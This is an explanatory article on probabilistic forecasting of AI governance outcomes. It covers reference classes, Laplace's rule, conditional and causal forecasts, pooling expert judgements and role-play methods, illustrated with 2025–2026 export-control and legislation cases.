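# Probabilistic forecasting of strategic and causal outcomes in AI governance

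## What does it mean to forecast an AI governance outcome?

Forecasting in AI governance means assigning probabilities to what governments and companies will do about artificial intelligence, and to the effects their policies would have. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. This broad definition covers statutes and treaties, but also an export licence, a company's choice to hold back a model, and a quiet request from an official to delay a launch.

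A forecast is a probability, or a probability distribution, that someone gives to a stated future outcome before anyone knows how it turns out. The probability is the forecaster's degree of belief, since nobody can rerun the years to 2030 and count how often the US government blocks a new model. If she puts the chance of that happening by 2030 at 50%, she should be as willing to bet on it as on a coin landing heads.

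A single result can't show that a 50% forecast was bad, since either result is compatible with it, but a long record of such forecasts can. Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events they give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

Many forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. AI governance has few past cases. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two models made by the American company Anthropic. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of those powers against a particular frontier model. A forecaster looking for precedents in May would have found none. Since an event without precedent can still happen, she would have had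 to decide which older, looser comparisons, such as drug approvals or export controls on encryption, were similar enough to use.

### Who makes the forecasts

Some forecasts come from surveys of expert panels. Others come from tournaments, in which many people forecast the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

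Public platforms such as Metaculus let anyone submit a probability, then display an aggregate. In late July 2026, the aggregate for Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was 21% for action within the year, based on 820 forecasters. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough probability. Developers have also built AI forecasting systems, in which a language model searches the news and returns a probability.

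The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

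Roughly once a month, the panellists get five or six questions with background data and write a rationale for each answer. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year. The organisers also award accuracy prizes using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they actually believe.

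The experts are the sort of people policymakers would consult, and they aren't a random sample of the field. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the aggregates barely moved. A bigger limitation is that the published figures are mostly medians. On questions where panellists could express their uncertainty, disagreement between forecasters made up about half of the total variation, so the forecasters behind a median of 50% may hold very different views.

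### Events, conditions and causes

The simplest kind of question is whether an event will happen by some date, such as a government restricting the release of an AI model. The answer is one probability, or one for each of several dates.

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some other event is observed, written P(Y|X). LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, had several of these, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panellists considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate probabilities for a slow world, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

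| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A conditional forecast only describes what someone would believe on learning that the condition holds, so the gap between the columns doesn't necessarily measure the effect of fast progress or the amount of risk that a slowdown would remove. In the same survey, the median expert expected the FBI to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if progress by 2030 is rapid. The state of AI in 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026, but learning about it would provide evidence about the path AI is already on, which can change the forecast for 2026.

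Policy advice usually needs a causal forecast, the probability of an outcome if somebody deliberately took an action, written P(Y|do X). Suppose Congress is considering a law that requires companies to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. Legislators want to know how the law would change the 5% in the table. If they ask a panel how likely catastrophe is given that a licensing law passes, they may get a number above 5% even from forecasters who think the law would help. This is because Congress might well pass such a law only after a frightening accident, and a world with frightening accidents is more dangerous. The accident is a confounder, a factor that influences both the policy and the outcome and so makes them correlated.

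In an earlier set of results, Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. They warn that the panel did not forecast AI's causal effect on those jobs, so the 4.8-point difference should not be read as an estimate of that effect.

### From a worry to a checkable question

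Many people believe or fear that governments will step in to stop dangerous AI, but nobody can score that claim as it stands. It lacks resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Murphy and colleagues point out that without such criteria, forecasters with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right. Even with careful drafting, they had to drop a question about AI use in school teaching because so many panellists had misread it.

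To turn this worry into a question, the Forecasting Research Institute had to specify the governments (the US, the UK or the EU), the action (restricting the initial public release of an AI system) and the reason (safety). The median expert gave this a 25% chance of happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave it a 50% chance by 2030.

An event just outside that wording followed almost at once. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was also supplying selected organisations with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. LEAP's survey closed the next day. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard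 Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert), and Fable 5 came back the next day.

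The episode did not count toward the forecast, though anyone who had worried in May that a government might pull a frontier model would have felt vindicated. The Forecasting Research Institute explained that the criterion was a restriction on a system's release, and that both models were already out. The ruling looks right for Fable 5. It is a little less clear for Mythos 5, which had only ever had a limited distribution, so someone could argue that its initial *public* release still lay ahead.

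The distinction between blocking a release and interrupting one matters. Panellists who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments typically regulate how a product is deployed and used, not the decision to publish it. The June directive fits their view fairly well. Still, the question was poorly suited to anyone mainly concerned with whether customers might suddenly lose access to a model. It also doesn't measure the size of a restriction, so an 18-day block on a first release would presumably count the same as a permanent one.

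Other forecasters have defined the same worry differently, so their probabilities aren't interchangeable. A very small prediction market, Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, was at 40% for the period before 2027. Its rules require a legal obligation and cover models already on the market, so an order like the June one would count if issued to OpenAI or xAI, but not if issued to Anthropic.

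Changing only the scope of a question can greatly change its forecast. In December 2024, 13 forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* and gave a probability of 89% to a rule that denied models to some entities, 10% to one that shut out at least 100 countries, and 3% to a total denial with no new licences or only secret ones.

Deadlines also matter. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) was about the interfaces through which outside software uses a generative model. In October 2025 the forecast stood at 1.9%, with a deadline at the end of that year. The directive arrived less than six months after that deadline, so the low forecast may have been sound even if a company planning for 2026 was wrong to take reassurance from it.

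Even a question with exact dates and wording can be disputed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, another public platform, had a question about new export controls that "explicitly target frontier AI model development" and take effect between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026. The June directive fell within those dates, but it controlled access to finished models, so an adjudicator has to decide whether that counts as targeting development.

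### Has a later government action resolved it?

The answer is probably no, though one case comes close. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI wrote that the US government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information). The public got the flagship version on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026).

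Here a government did hold up an initial public release for about two weeks because of security concerns, but it did not order the delay. The executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for reviewing new models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. OpenAI reluctantly went along with a request, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI may not have felt very free to refuse, since its main rival had received a letter about criminal penalties two weeks earlier.

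The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch the GPT-5.6 case, but no ruling appears to be public. If a request that a company obeys counts as a restriction, the event happened 16 days after the survey closed, and the median expert had given it only a 25% chance of happening by 2028. If only a binding order counts, the question still seems to be open.

The prominent cases since July have been companies' own decisions. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the release in September after internal tests. Two days later Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Neither decision is a government restriction, so neither resolves the question. Both should change the forecast, but it isn't obvious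 in which direction.

A strategic outcome depends on the choices of actors who respond to one another. A government deciding whether to block a model considers what the developer has already done, and the developer considers what the government might do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's panellists disagreed about how a developer's restraint affects government action. Some took Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold a Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and so expected governments to act soon, perhaps through enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Others thought that voluntary restraint substitutes for state action and makes it less urgent.

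A company can also hold back models and ask for regulation at the same time. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause doesn't count towards the LEAP question, but a testing law might if it let an agency stop a model before its first release.

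## How is a probability built from evidence?

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, then adjust it for whatever is different this time. Many also split the outcome into steps, ask experts, and combine the answers. A US Congress question that closed at the end of 2025 is convenient for trying these methods because most of the evidence is public and the outcome is known.

In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would enact a law before 1 January 2026 that substantively regulated AI or authorised its regulation. Both chambers had to pass a bill, and the president had to sign it or Congress had to override his veto. The bill had to name AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as mandatory safety standards or bans on certain uses. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws did not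 count.

Suppose a forecaster comes to this question on 17 July 2025, with five and a half months to go.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes her base rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) reports that Congress had never passed a law that created broad powers to regulate AI or prohibited uses of it. If she starts counting in January 2017, when members of Congress were beginning to introduce many AI bills, her reference class through June 2025 contains 17 half-years and no such law.

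If an event has never happened, its raw frequency is zero, but a forecast of 0% would mean the forecaster was certain it would not happen. Laplace's rule avoids this. If an event happened in s of n past periods, the probability for the next period is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After five years without the event, next year's probability is 1/7, about 14%. After 17 half-years without it, the probability for the next half-year is 1/19, or 5.3%.

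Laplace's rule assumes, before seeing any data, that every underlying frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With no data, it therefore gives a probability of 50%, which is high for a dramatic event. When the record is short, the estimate depends heavily on this starting assumption. After five years without an event, Laplace's rule gives 14% for the next year, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 8%. The choice of period also matters a little. If she treats the five years as 60 months, Laplace's approach gives 16% for the next twelve months.

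For events that have happened several times, forecasters often assume a constant yearly rate r. The probability of at least one event in t years is then 1 − exp(−rt). An event that happened three times in ten years has a rate of 0.3, so its probability over the next two years is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. This is lower than 60% (0.3 × 2) because some two-year periods would contain more than one event.

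Rates in AI policy have changed over time. Members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). A forecaster who expects a rate to rise can add up the yearly rates. Rates of 0.1 this year and 0.2 next year give a probability of 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%, of at least one event in the two years, while a constant 0.1 would give 18%. But she has to check that the rising rate is the rate of the event she is forecasting. For example, the number of federal proposals doubled while the number of broad federal AI laws stayed at zero.

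The choice of class makes far more difference than the choice of formula:

| Reference class | Record | Chance for the second half of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad AI regulation, half-years since 1956, when AI began as a research field | 0 of 139 | 0.7% |
| Broad AI regulation, half-years since January 2017 | 0 of 17 | 5.3% |
| The same, counting the Take It Down Act | 1 of 17 | 10.5% |
| Broad AI regulation, half-years since January 2023, after generative AI became popular | 0 of 5 | 14% |
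| Any federal law related to AI, 2016–2025 | 25 in 10 years | 71% |

The first four rows use Laplace's rule and the last uses the constant-rate formula. The count of 25 laws comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a forecaster in July 2025 would have had a slightly older figure.

The 71% is a reasonable estimate for federal laws that mention AI, but most of those laws don't regulate it. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 enacted bills since 2017, and nearly half of them were AI provisions in spending or defence bills. Others funded research or set rules for how agencies use AI.

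The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is a harder case. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's background note treated the act as a law about publishing content, not one that directly regulated AI systems. A forecaster who missed that note and counted the act would have doubled her base rate.

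Bills are another possible unit. In a conference poster on why the US has no AI safety law, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin counted 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025. Three passed, or 2%, and none of those was about AI safety. The 2% can't be used as the forecast because it is the chance that one bill passes, and the question was whether any would. If 100 bills each had an independent 2% chance, at least one would pass 87% of the time. That figure can't be used either, because real bills depend on the same congressional leaders, calendar and president, so they tend to fail together.

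There is no formula for choosing the reference class. A broad class has plenty of cases, but many of them are unlike the one at hand, while a narrow class may have hardly any. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) treats this as a basic trade-off, and quotes Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman as saying that finding the right class takes "both art and science". Someone forecasting company sales can test a choice of class against the past sales of many firms. Someone forecasting US AI legislation has much less history to test against, because there is only one Congress and it has been dealing with AI for less than a decade.

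One could therefore object that AI has no good reference class. The technology is new and changes quickly, so the record of a slower period may be useless for forecasting the next one. And if defensible classes give probabilities anywhere from 0.7% to 14%, the forecaster seems to be choosing her answer by choosing her class.

I think... 

A forecaster who rejects every reference class still bases her number on some half-remembered set of similar cases. Writing the class down lets other people criticise it. The objection also confuses the newness of AI with the newness of the event being forecast. This question is about whether Congress passes a law, and Congress has a long record in which most bills fail. Khan and colleagues report that 6.25% of all federal bills reach a final vote either way, compared with 4.23% of AI bills (their own counts give 2.7%). AI bills do somewhat worse than ordinary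 ones, but they don't look like a fundamentally different kind of bill. This reply is much weaker for outcomes with no comparable institution behind them, such as an AI-caused catastrophe. For those, a forecaster should try several classes and treat the spread between the resulting estimates as a measure of her uncertainty.

### Adjusting for the case at hand

The 5.3% ignores everything specific to 2025. Forecasters call a base rate the outside view, and a judgement from the details of the case the inside view. Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to combine them in 1979. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains it, the forecaster moves her best guess toward the average of the class and widens her range of uncertainty toward the range seen in the class. How far she moves depends on how predictable such outcomes are, according to *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting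 of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024). In symbols:

adjusted forecast = class average + k × (own guess − class average)

Here k ranges from 0, for guesses with no predictive value, to 1, for perfect guesses. If a congressional aide expects a bill to take 8 months, similar bills took 20 months on average, and k is 0.25, the adjusted forecast is 20 + 0.25 × (8 − 20), or 17 months.

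For a yes-or-no event, odds are easier to work with than probabilities. Odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 5.3% equals odds of 1 to 18. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the law were coming divided by its probability if the law weren't coming.

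In July 2025 some of the evidence suggested that a law was more likely. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. On 1 July the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. Suppose the forecaster thinks this much interest is twice as likely if a law is coming as it is if no law is coming.

The White House's position was evidence against a law. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office, and in February Vice President Vance had promised a plan that "avoids an overly precautionary regulatory regime". If she thinks such hostility is a fifth as likely when a law is coming as when one isn't, the new odds are 1/18 × 2 × 1/5, or 1 to 45, which is a probability of 2.2%.

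Both ratios are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. If she used a half instead of a fifth, the two adjustments would cancel and the forecast would return to 5.3%. She also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. Trump was president for about nine of the 17 half-years in her class, so the base rate already includes some of the effect of his opposition.

The relevant features are those that separate successes from failures within the class. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes 48 real AI-governance decisions from 2023 to 2025. It lists a ban on AI-voice robocalls as low in cost and adopted, and a comprehensive federal AI law as high in cost and not adopted. These examples fit a low forecast for broad regulation and a higher one for narrow bans. But the overall adoption rate in a set like this would make a poor base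 rate, because the measures researchers choose to list have usually advanced further than a typical bill.

### Splitting the outcome into steps

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, list the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters, which includes breaking a hard problem into tractable parts. If an outcome needs several things to happen in turn, its probability is the product of the steps:

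P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Small errors in the probabilities of individual steps compound when they are all in the same direction. Multiplying five steps at 80% each gives 33%, compared with 59% at 90% each and 17% at 70% each. A forecaster who is ten points too pessimistic about every step therefore ends up with about half the correct probability.

The probability of each step has to be conditional on the earlier steps happening. Our forecaster might give a 10% chance that one chamber passes a qualifying bill in time. If that happens, she gives the other chamber a 30% chance of passing the same text, and if both pass it, a 70% chance that it becomes law. Multiplying these gives an overall probability of 2.1%.

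The later probabilities are higher than one might expect from a Congress and a president with little appetite for regulation, because each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A bill that has passed one chamber probably has the leadership's support, and a Republican Congress is unlikely to send Trump a bill it expects him to veto. If the forecaster had estimated each step in isolation at 10%, 10% and 20%, she would have got 0.2%, a tenth of her actual estimate.

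A product also covers only one route to the outcome. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and the act often includes AI provisions. If she gives a 1% chance that binding AI rules will pass that way, her total rises to 3.1%. Leaving out routes makes the estimate too low, but a long list of far-fetched routes can inflate it. Ten independent routes at 2% each give a combined probability of 18%. Forecasters use conditional trees, a more elaborate version of this method, to find the early events that would most change a later forecast.

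### Asking experts

When there are few records to draw on, organisers ask experts. One established way to do this is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed for forecasting. Experts answer separately, a facilitator sends them a summary, and they respond to it in another round. Because everyone answers before seeing the others' views, a famous participant can't set the estimate for the whole group.

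Some experts decline to join a Delphi study or drop out of it. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used one in *Forecasting AI Progress* to rank research questions. They invited 32 experts, 15 took part, and 12 finished the second round. Choosing whom to invite is also a problem. Dardaman and Gupta argue that organisations tend to pick experts for their reputation, experience and communication skills, which don't guarantee accurate forecasts.

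RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a Delphi study on a question close to our forecaster's. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds. They doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical as the study went on. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action against catastrophic AI risks was unlikely in the near term.

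This supports a low forecast, but it's hard to say how low, because "unlikely" could mean 2% or 30%. The study was also about comprehensive action, while a single binding rule on AI systems could have met the RAND Forecasting Initiative's criteria. The experts may have grown more sceptical because they learned from one another's arguments, or just because they drifted toward the group. To get a usable probability, organisers have to ask for the numerical chance that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Some also use role-play or game models when the outcome depends on how rivals react.

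### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts give an event probabilities of 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 17.3% and the median is 10%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667, and the cube root of their product is 0.115, which converts back to a probability of 10.3%.

The mean is easiest to defend when one of the experts probably has the right model and nobody knows which. If each is equally likely to be right, the mean of 17.3% is the probability. The mean also preserves a minority's warning, which may or may not be desirable. If 99 people put a risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 50%, the mean is 0.6%, six times the estimate the other 99 gave.

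The median suits large panels in which some people will misread the question or type the wrong number. But it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If the third expert raised their forecast from 40% to 90%, the median would still be 10%.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is that when evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor, it multiplies the pooled odds by that factor too. If a committee approves a bill and all three experts double their odds, pooling their new answers gives 18.7%, the same as doubling the odds of the old pooled forecast. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities lacks this property. Averaging the new answers gives 26.4%, while doubling the odds of the old average gives 29.5%. The weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to answers near zero. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 2%, the original pooled forecast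 would have been 1.9% instead of 10.3%, and a single answer of 0% would have made it zero.

Some forecasters go further and push the pooled number away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the 10.3% becomes 3.7%. This makes sense if the experts hold different pieces of evidence that all point the same way, because each expert's forecast is then too cautious. If they've all read the same news, the adjustment counts that news several times. Finding out which rule is most accurate in practice requires testing them on resolved questions, such as those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

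### How the question resolved

Our forecaster has two estimates, 2.2% from the adjusted base rate and 3.1% from the steps. Combining them with the geometric mean of odds gives 2.6%. This may reduce the effect of mistakes in either estimate, but it adds no new information because both come from one person reading the same evidence.

The crowd gave a lower probability. One participant's record in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a personal forecast of 5% on 17 July 2025, when the consensus was 1%. The consensus was also 1% on 5 December, as was the final crowd forecast. A market on a similar question, Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, was priced at 1 cent on the dollar in mid-December.

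The consensus didn't fall as the deadline approached, which is a little odd. If the daily chance were constant, a 2.6% chance in mid-July would shrink to about 0.4% by 5 December. The consensus figures are whole percentages, so rounding may hide a decline. The daily chance may also have been higher in December, because Congress often leaves major bills until then.

No qualifying law passed, so the question resolved "no", but that result doesn't show whether 1%, 2.6% or 5% was the best forecast. Congress did pass its annual defence act that December, with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A forecaster who used the broadest class and put 71% on some AI-related law passing would have been right, but 71% would have been badly wrong for this question because the defence act didn't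 qualify.

The same method gives a starting point for 2027. In August 2026, Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the Take It Down Act as the only enacted law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. If 2026 ends without a qualifying law, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, for 2027.

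The evidence specific to the case has changed much more than the base rate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A forecaster should now give a bill a much better chance of passing the House. The later steps are harder, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and to override a Trump veto, Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

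## How can decisions by rival governments and companies be forecast?

When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, a trend line was little help in forecasting whether OpenAI or Google would follow. A pause by one company makes pausing safer for a rival that fears losing customers, but it also gives that rival a chance to take customers from the company that paused. The rival's decision depends on what each company's leaders expect the others to do, and those expectations can change in a day.

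Extrapolating trends works best when many separate decisions average out, as they do in yearly car sales. A treaty or a release ban depends on a few people, so one change of mind can break the pattern. There are also few past cases for estimating a base rate, and the people making the decision can read the forecast and respond to it.

To forecast decisions in a dispute between rival governments or companies, forecasters can get people to act out the dispute, look for similar disputes, model the bargaining mathematically, or run a wargame.

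### Acting out the dispute

In simulated interaction, a form of role-play, people act out a dispute, and the decision they reach becomes the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in June 2026 wanted to predict how OpenAI would answer the US government's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. She would write a short, neutral description of the dispute, a page about each role, such as the company's chief executive and an official at the Commerce Department, and a list of possible decisions: release on schedule, release to trusted partners first, or go to court.

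The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong ran the best-known tests of this method. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave each participant a role and told them to adopt it before reading about the dispute. Participants put on name badges and formed groups with one person in each role. They could hold formal meetings or talk privately, and they could improvise as long as they stayed in character. In the sessions Green ran, they usually had 30 minutes to an hour. Afterwards they marked the option on the list that matched their group's decision, or the decision they thought it would have reached with more time.

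Each group produces one forecast, so the organiser repeats the exercise with new groups. If OpenAI releases to trusted partners first in 6 out of 10 groups, the organiser predicts that decision and gives it a rough probability of 60%.

The share can be useful even when the most common answer is wrong. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a publisher and the International Institute of Forecasters. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance of the contract being cancelled, while role-playing gave 42%. Both methods rated an agreement as more likely, but the contract was cancelled. Someone who saw the 42% forecast would have had much more reason to prepare for that outcome.

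Imagining oneself in each role doesn't seem to be enough to forecast rivals' decisions. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* reports that this "role-thinking" did not improve accuracy. This may be because a person thinking alone has to guess how each side will react to the other, while people who act out the roles together see those reactions.

### How accurate was role-play?

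Green compared role-players with experts in game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and with students using unaided judgement, who read about a conflict and chose an outcome. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The combined results cover eight real conflicts, with 105 forecasts from role-plays, 101 from 23 game theorists and 354 from students. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were correct, and "Chance" is the score from choosing at random.

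| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telecoms takeover bid | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steelmaker's investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
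| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-players did best in every conflict. The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven of the eight, compared with three for the game theorists. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be, and the median answers favored game theorists, at 50% compared with 40% for role-play.

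Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more experience. Green and Armstrong, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by other experts with 169 by novices and found that the experts were little better, and that neither group did much better than guessing. High-confidence forecasts were also less accurate than low-confidence ones, with 28% correct compared with 41%, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

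These results warrant caution. They cover only eight conflicts, and the 40% for the takeover bid comes from four correct groups out of ten. For six of the conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of options after they knew the outcome, whereas a person forecasting OpenAI's response in advance would have to think of the right option herself. Writing the right option was difficult even with hindsight. When Green asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, most of them thought no option fully matched in three of the eight conflicts.

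The tests are also weaker evidence about game theory than they seem, because Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models. In the first test, they spent an average of just under 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students rated how far the game theorists' explanations showed that they had applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Some experts had declined to take part because they thought the theory was unsuited to the task, and the economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

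The blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) reports that Gary Bolton, another critic, argued that designing a good role-play requires some game theory. If so, the two methods aren't really rivals. But knowing which parties and incentives matter is very different from solving a model, and someone could write decent role descriptions without equations.

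In a ninth conflict, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% for role-players. With this conflict added to the original six, accuracy was 37% for the game theorists and 28% for the students. Armstrong argued for leaving it out because nobody had played the consumers, so the role-play had no opposing side. That is a sensible reason, but he gave it after seeing the results, and the exclusion removed the only conflict in which the game theorists came first.

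Armstrong wasn't an independent judge either. He and colleagues had run the role-plays for three of the eight conflicts. He also says he told Green before peer review, with the editor's permission, that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept the 2002 paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. He did call for a replication by someone who expected game theory to do better.

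The advantage of role-play is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but much of the evidence comes from two researchers who favoured the method, and most of it concerns disputes over pay and business. The only conflict between governments was over the Euphrates, and it seems to have been fairly easy to forecast, since half the students got it right just by reading about it.

### Learning from similar disputes

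Forecasting with structured analogies takes fewer people than role-play because it needs only a few experts and an administrator. Each expert lists past disputes that resemble the current one, rates how similar they are, and matches each outcome to one of the possible decisions in the current dispute. The administrator then turns these answers into a forecast, so the experts never have to predict the result directly.

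For the GPT-5.6 request, a former official might list three occasions when a government informally asked a company to delay a product. Suppose she rates their similarity at 8, 5 and 3 out of 10, and the company complied in the first and third cases. A simple rule is to predict the outcome of the most similar case, which is compliance. To get a probability of compliance, the administrator could weight the cases by similarity, which gives (8 + 3)/(8 + 5 + 3), or 69%. With only three cases, he should treat that figure as a starting point.

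Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the procedure on eight conflicts. Its forecasts were correct 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Accuracy rose to 60% when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but it did not improve when experts worked together.

The 60% is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable subset of experts, who may have been better forecasters anyway. Few people have direct experience of anything close to a government blocking an AI model. Someone who worked on export controls for encryption software would be a reasonable choice, but an AI researcher who had only read about those controls would lack the required direct experience.

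### Modelling the bargaining

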